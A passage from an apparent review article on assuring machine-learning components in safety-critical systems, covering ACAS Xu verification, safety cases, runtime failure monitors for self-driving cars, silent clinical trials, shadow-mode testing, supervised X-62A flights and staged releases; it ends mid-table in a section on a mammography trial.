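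The networks are small enough for formal verification, and they became a standard test case for it. A solver takes a range of inputs, such as all encounters with an intruder at certain distances and angles, and tries to prove that the network gives acceptable advice for every input in that range. Hawkins and colleagues cite one project that checked for inconsistent alerts and another that found regions in which a network would always advise a weak left turn.

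Neither result proves that the aircraft will miss each other. Each piece of advice alters the aircraft's course, which changes the next input and may switch the system to a different network. A series of turns that each look reasonable could still end in a collision. To rule this out, researchers have to analyse the networks and the aircraft together.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the networks' safety by working backwards from collisions. They divided the possible positions and headings into small cells, so that each network gave one answer per cell, and traced which cells could lead to a collision. If none of those cells had contained a position from which an encounter could begin, they would have proved the approximated system safe. Instead, they found that the networks could let the aircraft collide.

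They had made the problem easy for the networks by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight. Real conditions include encounters that meet or nearly meet these assumptions, as well as harder ones. The finding is therefore strong evidence against that prototype, though it does not show how often such encounters would occur.

This is one of the clearest cases in which analysis found a dangerous fault before deployment. It also shows how a team could prove many properties of a component and still miss the fault. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a proven property of a model gives practical assurance only if engineers connect it to what the system has to do. The problem is worse for cameras. Engineers can prove that a network's answer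 stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06, but Hawkins and colleagues note that this proof gives little assurance about how the network will perform in rain.

### A cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace has taken a simpler network closer to use. Its Recommended Cruise Level function uses a compact neural network to suggest efficient altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the company chose it as a low-risk trial. The pilot makes every decision, and the function has the assurance level for failures with minor effects.

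Collins gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and methods, and its test results. The two then agreed on what evidence would show that the network complied with existing rules, and the FAA approved that agreement. Cofer, who wrote this account with two others, works for Collins. The account gives no test results and mentions no finding that changed the network, so it shows that a regulator can accept this kind of evidence but not that the evidence made the function safer.

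The same paper reports that the FAA is concerned that the draft international standard for machine learning in aviation puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

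The FAA is right to want tests of the finished model, because a good process can produce a bad one. But these tests can't establish very low failure rates on their own, and they cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include. SMIRK's testers measured the finished component on about 209,000 images, which were informative because of an earlier decision to keep the construction worker out of the training data.

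### What demonstrations leave out

The people who run a demonstration usually choose what to demonstrate. Borg and colleagues picked conditions simple enough for a complete safety case, and Collins picked a function that could do little harm. These choices are sensible for trying out a method, but success in such cases is weak evidence that the method will work on harder problems. Projects that run out of money or fail to produce a convincing safety case are also less likely to be published.

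Few demonstrations lead to a product that people use. Borg and colleagues warn against ever putting SMIRK in a real vehicle. Its final tests used the same simulator as its training. In that simulator, hardly anything varied except the clouds, and every human figure had the same radar signature. EASA illustrates its guidance with cases such as a landing system and automatic taxiing, but has only partly applied the guidance to them.

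The most serious weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Nobody built a second SMIRK without early assurance, so nobody knows whether a team that tested thoroughly at the end would have found the same problems. SMIRK's open software would make such an experiment fairly cheap. Some teams could follow the York stages from the start, while others, given the same number of hours, worked however they liked and tested only at the end. The organisers could then run every system through scenarios that none of the teams had seen. The results would not show how the systems perform on real roads, but they would be better evidence than another single demonstration.

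### Whether early fixes are cheaper

A common argument for early assurance is that faults cost more to fix the longer they go unnoticed. In 2001, the software engineers Barry Boehm and Victor Basili wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is often 100 times as expensive as fixing it during requirements and design. They put the ratio at about five for small, non-critical systems.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. They found that issues resolved in later phases did not consistently or substantially take more effort than issues resolved soon after they arose. They suggest that the effect of delay on effort may be a historical relic that now appears only in certain kinds of project.

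This is good evidence against a universal multiplier, and anyone who quotes the figure of 100 for a new project should explain why it would apply. It is weaker evidence about safety-critical products, because Menzies and colleagues measured the effort of resolving an issue, which leaves out recalls, lawsuits and injuries. For example, changing a line of code in Uber's test car might have taken as long after the crash that killed a woman in Tempe as before it.

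No published study appears to have measured how the cost of fixing an ML component depends on when the fix is made. Late fixes may cost less because retraining can be largely automatic and a company such as Waymo can update its whole fleet quickly. But retraining can also have side effects, so the team has to repeat much of its testing, which may raise the cost.

A late fix can also use up the independent test data. Suppose the SMIRK team had responded to the verification results by training on the construction worker. Generating the images would have been easy, because the team already had the scripts. But it would then have needed a new figure to test whether the component could handle unfamiliar clothes, and it had already used all eight of its human figures. With real roads or patients, collecting new test data could cost far more than retraining.

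The case for early assurance is therefore stronger where a fault affects something expensive to replace, such as a dataset or a choice of sensor, or where people would be exposed to the fault before anyone found it. It shouldn't rest on a general claim that faults are cheaper to fix early.

### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

Critics say safety cases invite confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people asked to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is, and that they would do better to look for ways it could be unsafe.

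The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

SMIRK has milder signs of the same problem. The limit on repeated misses was looser in the results than in the requirements, the worst-affected figure received no comment, and two collisions were counted as passes. Nothing suggests that the team meant to mislead. People overlook such slips more easily when they get the result they hoped for.

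Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework requires developers to record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and then refute each one or openly accept the remaining risk. For SMIRK, one defeater might have been that the anomaly check rejects people whose clothes were not in the training data. To refute it, the team would have had to count misses separately for each figure and compare them with the limit.

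This is an improvement, but it depends on somebody thinking of the right defeater and wanting to pursue it. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that practical ways of handling defeaters and confirmation bias are still limited. They also note that engineers sometimes write safety arguments to document decisions they have already made. As a remedy, they propose templates with questions about people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and surroundings for each phase of a vehicle's life. The templates should help developers avoid overlooking topics, but they are less likely to help with wishful thinking, since a developer can fill in every box with favourable evidence.

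*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that conventional safety cases assume a stable system that engineers understand before they build it. Developers of large AI models often discover what a model can do only after training it, and an outside supplier may change the model without notice. The paper therefore proposes a safety case that changes as new test results come in. A government body or accredited third party would check it, and a registry would keep the verified versions. The paper illustrates the approach with a system for evaluating government tenders, so its value for brakes or flight controls is still untested.

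Outside checking addresses confirmation bias more directly than a better template does, because the checker has less reason to want the system to pass. The registry could also help, since a reviewer comparing versions would notice a limit that had changed from 1% to 3%. But the checker must be sufficiently independent of the project. SMIRK's verification engineers had not helped build the model, but they belonged to the same research consortium and agreed that it met every requirement. Outsiders can see the discrepancies only because the team published its requirements and detailed counts for each group of pedestrians, which few commercial developers do.

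## Laboratory experiments on warning signs before failure

SMIRK's anomaly check rejected the construction worker because he looked unfamiliar, although the detector had usually recognised him correctly. A runtime monitor like this is useful only if it warns of most failures early enough for the car or its driver to respond, and rarely raises false alarms. Researchers have tested such monitors mostly on simulated cars, which can crash hundreds of times without hurting anyone.

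### How monitors compute a warning

One signal comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. If it has learned only from normal driving, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar scenes badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt images:

Error = (1/n) × Σ (original value − rebuilt value)²

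Here n is the number of pixels times the number of colour channels. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used this signal in a monitor called SelfOracle. They fitted a statistical curve to the errors from normal driving and used it to set the alarm threshold. In one example, the average error is about 0.038. A threshold of 0.056 would flag 5% of normal images, and 0.065 would flag 1%.

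A second signal is disagreement among networks trained on the same data from different random starting values. Suppose five networks choose steering angles of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees. Their average is 2 degrees and their variance (the average squared distance from that average) is 0.4. If they choose −8, −1, 2, 5 and 12 degrees, the average is still 2, but the variance is 43.6. A car that follows the average would steer the same way in both cases, but the larger variance in the second is a good reason to slow the car down.

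Monitors can also measure how far an input lies from the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list many ways to do this, including the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

The vector z describes the new input, μ is the average of the training data, and Σ describes how the features vary together. For example, suppose brightness and contrast have a correlation of 0.9 in the training images. An image two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. An image two standard deviations above average on brightness and two below on contrast has a distance of 8.9, because that combination is much rarer.

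The last signal is the model's own confidence. A classifier gives each class a score z and usually converts the scores into probabilities:

Probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

If the classifier scores "pedestrian" 4 and "cyclist" 1, it is 95% confident of a pedestrian when T is 1 and 82% when T is 2. Developers adjust T to calibrate a model's confidence, a method called temperature scaling. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison in which the highest class probability was the best warning signal overall, though no method was best on every dataset. A network that outputs only a steering angle has no class probabilities, so the driving experiments below relied on other signals.

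### SelfOracle and the first driving tests

Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle on three steering networks that had learned to drive in sunshine. They ran each network on three tracks in eight conditions, including rain, snow, fog and a day-night cycle, for a total of 72 simulations. The car drove at up to 30 mph. They counted an alarm as correct only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

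With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the best version caught 77% of 526 failures. It raised false alarms in 4.6% of windows in normal conditions and in 11.9% of the windows in changed conditions where no failure followed. With the threshold set for 1%, it caught 56% of the failures, and the false alarm rates fell to 0.2% and 5.2%. The paper's introduction reports the 77% alongside a false alarm rate of 1%, but no version in its results achieved both.

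Predictions hardly got worse when the researchers asked for warnings up to six seconds ahead, which is suspicious because a failure should be harder to predict from further away. Stocco and Calzana caution that the weather on their tracks worsened gradually by design, so early signs were nearly always present. SelfOracle may have been detecting bad weather more than approaching crashes.

About 28% of the monitor's alarms in changed conditions were correct, but only because failures were common there. Suppose a real car fails once in 1,000 hours. An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so a false alarm rate of 4.6% means about 55 false alarms an hour, or 55,000 for every failure. The stricter threshold reduces the number per failure to about 2,400, but the monitor then misses 44% of failures. False sepsis alarms have the same cause, the rarity of the event, and car crashes are far rarer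 than sepsis.

### Disagreement between networks

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested disagreement in the same simulator. The 265 failures in the study came from extreme weather, milder weather, and deliberately faulty networks driving in sunshine.

An ensemble of ten networks detected every failure one second ahead, 98% two seconds ahead and 88% three seconds ahead. SelfOracle detected 94%, 79% and 64% at the same intervals. On average, 21% of the ensemble's alarms were false, compared with 40% of SelfOracle's. Increasing the ensemble to 50 networks reduced its share of false alarms to 4%. The ten-network ensemble took less than five milliseconds per image, so speed is not an obstacle.

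Grewal and colleagues also tried a method that needs only one network. It runs the network many times on the same image, randomly switching off some neurons each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. It caught nearly as many failures as the ensembles, but more than 60% of its alarms were false.

The ensemble results are impressive but probably too optimistic. Grewal and colleagues reported each method at the threshold that worked best in these tests, which a developer could not know in advance. They also counted false alarms only in normal sunshine, with one normal run for each of the three sets of failures. The results therefore do not show how often an ensemble would stop a car that was coping well with light fog.

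### Monitoring the whole driving system

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested a monitor on a complete self-driving system, which is much more complex than a steering network on an empty track. The system was Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, run in a simulator with other traffic. The monitor uses the objects Apollo detects, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and its control commands. From the latest ten frames, it estimates whether the car will collide within three seconds.

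The new monitor was tested in two situations, a motorway where other cars cut in and a junction with crossing traffic. The table compares its results with those of the earlier monitors. For the Apollo monitor, the table counts only warnings that lasted at least three frames in a row.

| Monitor and test | Failures caught | False alarms | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, changing weather | 77% | 4.6% of three-second windows in normal driving | At least 4 seconds |
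| Ensemble of ten, weather and faulty networks | 88% | 23% of alarms | 3 seconds |
| Apollo monitor, motorway | 33% | 1% of safe frames (target) | 2.0 seconds on average |
| Apollo monitor, junction | 83% | 1% of safe frames (target) | 2.1 seconds on average |

The false alarm rates use different units, so the table can't be used to rank the monitors. Cheng and colleagues did compare their monitor with a version of SelfOracle under the same conditions. That version caught 29% of the motorway collisions and 68% of those at the junction.

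Requiring several frames in a row is important because a single-frame warning can easily precede a collision by chance. The simulation produced about 20 frames a second, so each three-second window contained about 60 chances to raise an alarm. A monitor that flagged 5% of frames at random, independently of one another, would catch about 95% of collisions. SelfOracle caught 97% of the motorway collisions and beat the new monitor when the researchers allowed 5% false alarms and accepted a single frame as a warning. When they required ten frames in a row, SelfOracle caught 12% and the new monitor 35%.

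Cheng and colleagues then used the monitor's mistakes to improve it. In each of five rounds, they ran ten new scenarios, favouring conditions similar to those it had judged least accurately, and retrained it on the results. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of dangerous frames it flagged rose from 47% to 54% on the motorway, but only from 76% to 78% at the junction.

This is a direct attempt to use measurement to guide redesign, but the evidence that it works is modest. Retraining on randomly chosen scenarios raised the motorway figure to 51%, so much of the gain may have come from having more data. The original 47% was also an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of about 8 points, which is larger than the whole improvement. The gain was larger on collisions that the first version had missed, from 25% to 40% of dangerous frames on the motorway. Some of that gain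 would be expected from any retrained monitor, because the researchers had chosen those cases based on the first version's failures.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

In 2023, Joris Guérin and colleagues argued that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong goal for a safety monitor, because a model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. A monitor that is excellent at spotting new kinds of image may therefore be poor at spotting the model's errors.

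Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with road signs. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside the domain but may be nearly absent from the training data. The network may also fail to learn a sign that the data do include. A monitor that measures distance from the training data might flag the first two signs but is unlikely to flag the third.

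Grewal and colleagues' results show this gap clearly. The table gives the share of failures each monitor caught, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead:

| Cause of failure | SelfOracle | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 95% | 100% |
| Milder weather | 84% | 92% |
| Faulty network in familiar sunshine | 57% | 95% |

SelfOracle monitors only the camera image. In the last row, the image was normal and the fault was in the driving network. SelfOracle's false alarms also more than doubled in unfamiliar conditions that the car handled safely.

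This supports Guérin's objection to measuring unfamiliarity alone, but not a general case against runtime monitors. Disagreement between networks comes closer to measuring whether the system can respond correctly. Researchers can also score monitors on whether they catch errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) penalises a monitor for each object-detector error it misses. It also counts lost availability, since a monitor that kept stopping the car needlessly would otherwise appear very safe.

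Hodge and colleagues found that some researchers still equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". They recommend setting a measurable target for the monitor at the specification stage, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a required detection rate. This is sensible as long as the target refers to dangerous errors, not unfamiliar images.

### Models that look equal until conditions change

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, described a problem they called underspecification. A network can usually fit its training data in many ways that do equally well on an ordinary test, and random details of training determine which one it learns. The researchers trained copies of a medical imaging model that differed only in their random starting values. The copies performed similarly on ordinary test images but differed much more on images from a type of camera missing from the training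 data.

A good test score therefore partly reflects the training procedure, not only the model that a company releases. If the company retrains with the same data and settings, the new model may behave differently in fog even if it gets the same score.

The driving experiments fit this account, although they were not designed to test it. Grewal and colleagues kept only networks that could drive several laps in sunshine without leaving the road, yet these networks disagreed enough in bad weather for their disagreement to predict most failures. Underspecification allows the networks in an ensemble to learn different solutions, so their disagreement can serve as a warning signal. The signal fails if all the networks learn the same wrong solution, because they will then agree.

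Monitors vary between training runs too. Cheng and colleagues trained theirs three times and got similar AUROCs on the motorway, averaging 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.016. But at the threshold for 1% false alarms, the monitor flagged an average of 18% of dangerous frames, with a standard deviation of 9 points. This variation is a good reason to test the exact copy of a monitor that will go into the car, at the threshold it will use. It is not quite what D'Amour described, since the test data stayed the same and there were only three runs.

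### Estimating performance in the current situation

A different approach is to record how often a component fails in each kind of situation and act on the record when that situation returns. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tried this on an object detector with 10,000 real road photographs, sorted by weather and time of day. They estimate the share of people that the detector finds in each situation as:

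(found + 1) / (found + missed + 2)

The added numbers keep the estimate away from 0% and 100% when there are few observations. For example, the detector missed the only truck in the foggy night-time images, and the formula gives 33% instead of 0%.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
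| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The collapse in fog barely shows in the overall figure because so few of the people appear in fog. Herd and colleagues treat the foggy case mainly as a lack of data, which would justify either restricting the car's use or collecting more images. With only 22 results, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%, assuming the results are independent. Even 44% is well below the clear-day figure, so the restriction seems justified before anyone collects more data. The main doubt is whether the results are independent, since several of the 22 people may appear in the same photograph.

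The car also has to identify which situation it is in. If it estimates an 80% chance that it is raining, the method assigns 0.8 of a failure to rain and 0.2 to dry weather. Herd and colleagues tested the effect of misidentification by moving clear-day results into the foggy category. Moving even a small number made the detector look noticeably better in fog than it was.

The method does not predict whether the detector will miss a particular pedestrian. It counts a distant, half-hidden person the same as one directly in front of the car, and gives old results as much weight as new ones. Adding more conditions quickly reduces the data available for each situation, because ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 situations. The method also cannot warn about a situation that nobody listed.

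### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

Even an accurate alarm may come too late, or trigger a response that does more harm than good. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated robot arms that move household objects. They saved the simulation's state at regular points during 1,562 attempts, then replayed it from those points to see what would have happened if the robot had carried on or tried a fixed recovery movement. They also calculated how much would be lost by a third response, stopping and starting again.

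In one set of 66 failures, only 14 had any saved point from which the robot had at least an even chance of success if it carried on. With the recovery movement available, 34 had such a point, and the last one typically came around step 64 of 220. One of the monitors raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

They also calculated how many false alarms that monitor could afford if each alarm made the robot start again. In 1,000 attempts:

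- The robot fails about 137 times, and the monitor catches about 121 of these failures.
- Each catch saves the rest of a doomed attempt, worth about 0.09 of a restart, so the total saving is about 11 restarts.
- Each false alarm costs about 1.24 restarts, because the robot must also repeat work that was going well.
- The monitor breaks even at about 9 false alarms, or 1% of the successful attempts.

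The monitor raised false alarms in 7.25% of the successful attempts, or about 63 times, so ignoring it would have been better. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2% to 3.3% of successful attempts. The monitors came out ahead in 61 of 75 comparisons on standard measures of accuracy and timing, but acting on their alarms was not clearly better than ignoring them in any of 15 comparisons.

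These break-even rates don't apply to cars, because they were based on lost time and restarts. A missed failure that could kill someone justifies many more false alarms. The result also depended on how often the robot failed. With a deliberately weakened robot that failed in 34% of attempts, one monitor did save money. A developer of car brakes needs to make the same comparison using the car's own failure rate and the consequences of missed failures and false alarms, which the driving studies did not do.

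The robot study also showed that a monitor can score well just by tracking elapsed time. Every failure ended at the time limit, while most successes finished sooner, so counting the elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. When the researchers looked only at the early part of each attempt, one monitor's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.64. Anyone who reports a high AUROC for failure prediction should first compare it with the AUROC from elapsed time alone.

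### What simulated crashes leave out

None of the three driving experiments connected the monitor to the brakes. The researchers compared alarms with crashes that still happened, so they measured the share of failures detected rather than prevented. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 1.9 seconds to stop from 30 mph. From 65 mph it needs about 4.2 seconds, twice the average warning on the simulated motorway. Slowing down or steering away can still prevent a collision or make it less severe, but two seconds leaves little time for a driver who isn't already paying attention.

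Simulated failures are also far too frequent to show how a monitor would perform in daily use. A quarter of the motorway test scenarios and about half of the junction scenarios ended in a collision, whereas a real fleet would drive safely nearly all the time. The tests included only a few hours of safe driving, too little to estimate reliably how often a monitor would stop a vehicle needlessly.

The simulated world is also narrower than the real one. Cheng and colleagues made Apollo process simulated sensor data instead of giving it the true positions of other cars, so its perception errors remained in the test. But they drew the training and test scenarios from the same two situations, and they acknowledge that real sensors, vehicles and traffic may produce different signals. The experiments show that some failures give usable warning in principle, but they don't establish a detection rate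 or false alarm rate for any car on a public road.

### From a warning to a redesign

Suppose a driverless shuttle is travelling at 30 mph in fog, and its networks give conflicting outputs about whether a grey shape ahead is a person. The disagreement stays above the threshold for three frames, so the shuttle brakes at once, without first determining which network is right. This fallback protects only the people there at the time.

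Engineers then review the recording and find that the shape was a pedestrian the main detector missed. One miss could be chance, so they check the detector's record in similar conditions and find that it detected 5 of 22 people. They stop running the shuttle in fog at dawn and dusk. Narrowing the operational design domain in this way takes a day and is easy to reverse, while a new model may take months.

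Next, they collect more foggy images, keep some for testing, and retrain the detector on the rest. If it then meets its target on the test images, and repeating the tests for other conditions shows that retraining hasn't made it worse there, they can lift the restriction. If it still misses people, more images may not help, because the camera may not capture enough detail in fog. The team would have to redesign the shuttle, for example by adding a different sensor or lowering its speed when visibility is poor.

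The team should test the response to an alarm as carefully as the alarm itself. In the robot experiments, replacing a restart with the recovery movement reduced the penalty from the same alarms by a factor of 3 to 13. But with one weakened robot, the change meant that only 43 of 51 failures could still be rescued, down from 50. For the shuttle, braking hard in fog could cause a rear-end collision, so a gentler stop may be safer when the shape is still far away.

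## Shadow running and staged trials before full use

A retrained detector can pass every test on stored images and still fail on a live camera feed. Stored images also can't show how a driver or a nurse will react to its output. To find out, developers have to put the component in its real setting before anyone depends on it, and there are four main ways to do so:

| Design | What happens | What it can answer | What it can't show |
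|---|---|---|---|
| Silent mode (shadow running) | The component runs on live data, but nobody sees its outputs and nothing acts on them | Whether it works on the data this site produces, and how many alarms it would raise | How people respond, or what its actions would have led to |
| Supervised use with limits | The component acts within set boundaries while a person stands ready to take over | Whether it copes when its own actions change what happens next | How it performs without the supervisor or outside the boundaries |
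| Staged release | A few users, sites or vehicles get it first | Whether it causes problems in ordinary use | Faults too rare to appear in a small group |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets it | Whether people do better with it than without it | Whether the result holds elsewhere or for the next version |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing learned controllers in a similar order, first on stored scenarios and in simulation, then in shadow mode, then in a limited release. The team moves to full use only after it has tested its monitoring and its way of returning to the old version.

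### A kidney model that failed in silent mode

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which infants will need surgery. Accurate predictions could spare the others painful tests. On images held back from the development data, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%.

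From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on images from new clinic visits. The clinicians couldn't see the predictions and treated their patients as usual. The AUROC fell to 0.50, and the model flagged all 523 kidneys, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

The team noticed that the new patients were younger, that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and that the images looked different. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the model had learned from JPEG files, while the new images were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.85. The team then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which the AUROC was 0.91.

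This is among the clearest published cases of measurement guiding redesign. The team found the fault before any clinician had seen a prediction, and tested the repair on fresh data. The original test could not have revealed the fault, because the held-back images had the same format as the rest.

The repaired model still had a specificity of only 54%. Of the 711 kidneys, 75 were obstructed. The model flagged about 73 of these and about 293 of the other 636, so only about one flag in five was correct. Whether the model helps depends on what doctors do with a flag. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* leaves such questions, including the risk of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily), to later studies in which clinicians see the outputs.

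In silent mode, a correct warning may also count as a false alarm if a doctor treats the patient early and the patient never becomes seriously ill.

Many silent trials measure less than they could. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for running one. Most reported AUROC and similar metrics, but far fewer checked the outputs against the patients' actual conditions. In a more practical trial, a British team ran chest X-ray software in silent mode and used the results to choose its settings and prepare a safety case, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

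### Shadow running in cars

In September 2016, Tesla announced that its Autopilot driver-assistance system would rely more on radar. Radar works in rain and smoke, but metal reflects it so strongly that the bottom of a soda can may look like a large obstacle, as Fortune (2016) explained. Overhead signs and bridges can also look like obstacles where the road dips.

Tesla planned to begin in shadow mode, according to its statement, which Tech Insider reproduced as *Upgrading Autopilot*. Each car would compare the moments when it would have braked with what the driver did, and upload the result. If several cars drove safely past the same object, Tesla would add it to a list of harmless objects. The cars would start braking mildly for objects detected by radar only when the data showed that false braking would be rare.

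The main advantage of this method is that it accumulates mileage quickly. If 100,000 customers each drive 30 miles a day, their cars cover 3 million miles daily. One day without false braking would show, with 95% confidence, a rate below one per million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, each also driving 30 miles a day, would need 1,000 days.

However, the statement describes a plan and gives no error rates. The driver is also an imperfect standard. If the driver fails to notice a pedestrian and narrowly misses them, the system's correct decision to brake will look like a false alarm.

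Shadow running suits an emergency brake better than a system that steers continuously. If the shadow system would have moved left, the car would have been somewhere else a second later, and other drivers might have reacted. From then on, the recording no longer matches what the system would have faced. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a partial solution, in which Waymo drove on public roads with a safety driver, then simulated what would have happened without one and estimated the collision rate. The estimate depends on models of human drivers, which the paper describes as fairly uncertain.

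### Supervised tests in the air and on a track

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it. In December 2022, learned agents (programs trained in simulation to fly and fight) flew it 12 times against simulated opponents, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent at any time.

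The team increased the difficulty in steps. In September 2023 the aircraft faced a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The limits included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet, according to *Autonomy for the World* by Shield AI, which supplied some of the agents.

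Testing changed the software at several points:

- Early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. The team added one before live flights began, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reported.
- The first flights differed in some ways from the simulations, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the dogfighting programme.
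- Pilots found that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively before firing its gun. They suggested a rule linking closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the training. Shield AI says precision and safety improved immediately, but gives no figures.

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. That figure doesn't measure how much the agents improved, and the military has classified the results of the dogfights.

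The safety pilots never had to take over in 21 flights, but at 95% confidence that record is compatible with a takeover rate as high as 13% per flight. Even that bound assumes the software stayed the same, but engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

The tests are better evidence for the value of early measurement in a real setting. James Valpiani, who then headed the Air Force's test pilot school, told Prince in *The AI Test Force* that the aircraft's safeguards made it possible to fly very immature software that might perform poorly. The safety of such testing depends on the quality of the supervision. Uber also had a human supervisor in its test car in Tempe, but it left one operator alone and rarely checked whether she was watching the road.

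Live flights continued to produce surprises. In a 2025 project on evading missiles, crews watched the agents in a high-fidelity simulator before flying with them. Aerospace America reported that, in the air, one agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, instead of banking left and pulling up, which left the crew floating out of their seats. In April 2026, agents used live infrared data to steer the X-62A towards airborne targets and made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). By July, an agent was also flying a standard F-16 with a pilot on board, though Valpiani said that many hard questions about the trustworthiness of combat AI remained (DARPA, 2026).

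Supervised tests can also keep a component from moving to the next stage. *Lab2Car* (2024) describes how engineers at the self-driving company Motional tested a learned driving planner on a private track. In a basic configuration, it failed to stop for the vehicle ahead, and the safety driver had to take over twice. A software layer that corrected unsafe plans fixed this, but the car repeatedly got stuck after stopping. Motional kept the learned planner off public roads and tested a conventional one there instead, around casino pick-up areas in Las Vegas.

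### Releasing to a few users first

A staged release exposes fewer people to a fault but makes the fault harder to notice. Suppose a faulty update would cause 20 school-bus violations in ten weeks across a whole robotaxi fleet, roughly the number that Austin's school district counted for Waymo in autumn 2025. If the company sends the update to 5% of its cars for two weeks, it should expect 0.2 violations and has about an 82% chance of seeing none. Even ten weeks at 5% would produce only one on average.

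A staged release therefore works well for catching frequent faults, such as a car braking for every bridge. To find rarer faults, the company would do better to test the dangerous situations deliberately before any release.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested an arrangement in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10 and one radiologist read the rest, with the software marking suspicious areas. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or the usual one.

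The obvious danger was that most women in the AI group would lose their second reader. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, but these can take two years to appear. The researchers therefore planned an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and that the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

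The difference in detection was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052), but the analysis only had to check that detection had not declined. Because there was no sign of a decline, the researchers could enrol the remaining women and wait for the interval-cancer results without knowingly giving half the women worse screening.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the main results. The detection rates in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*:

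| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
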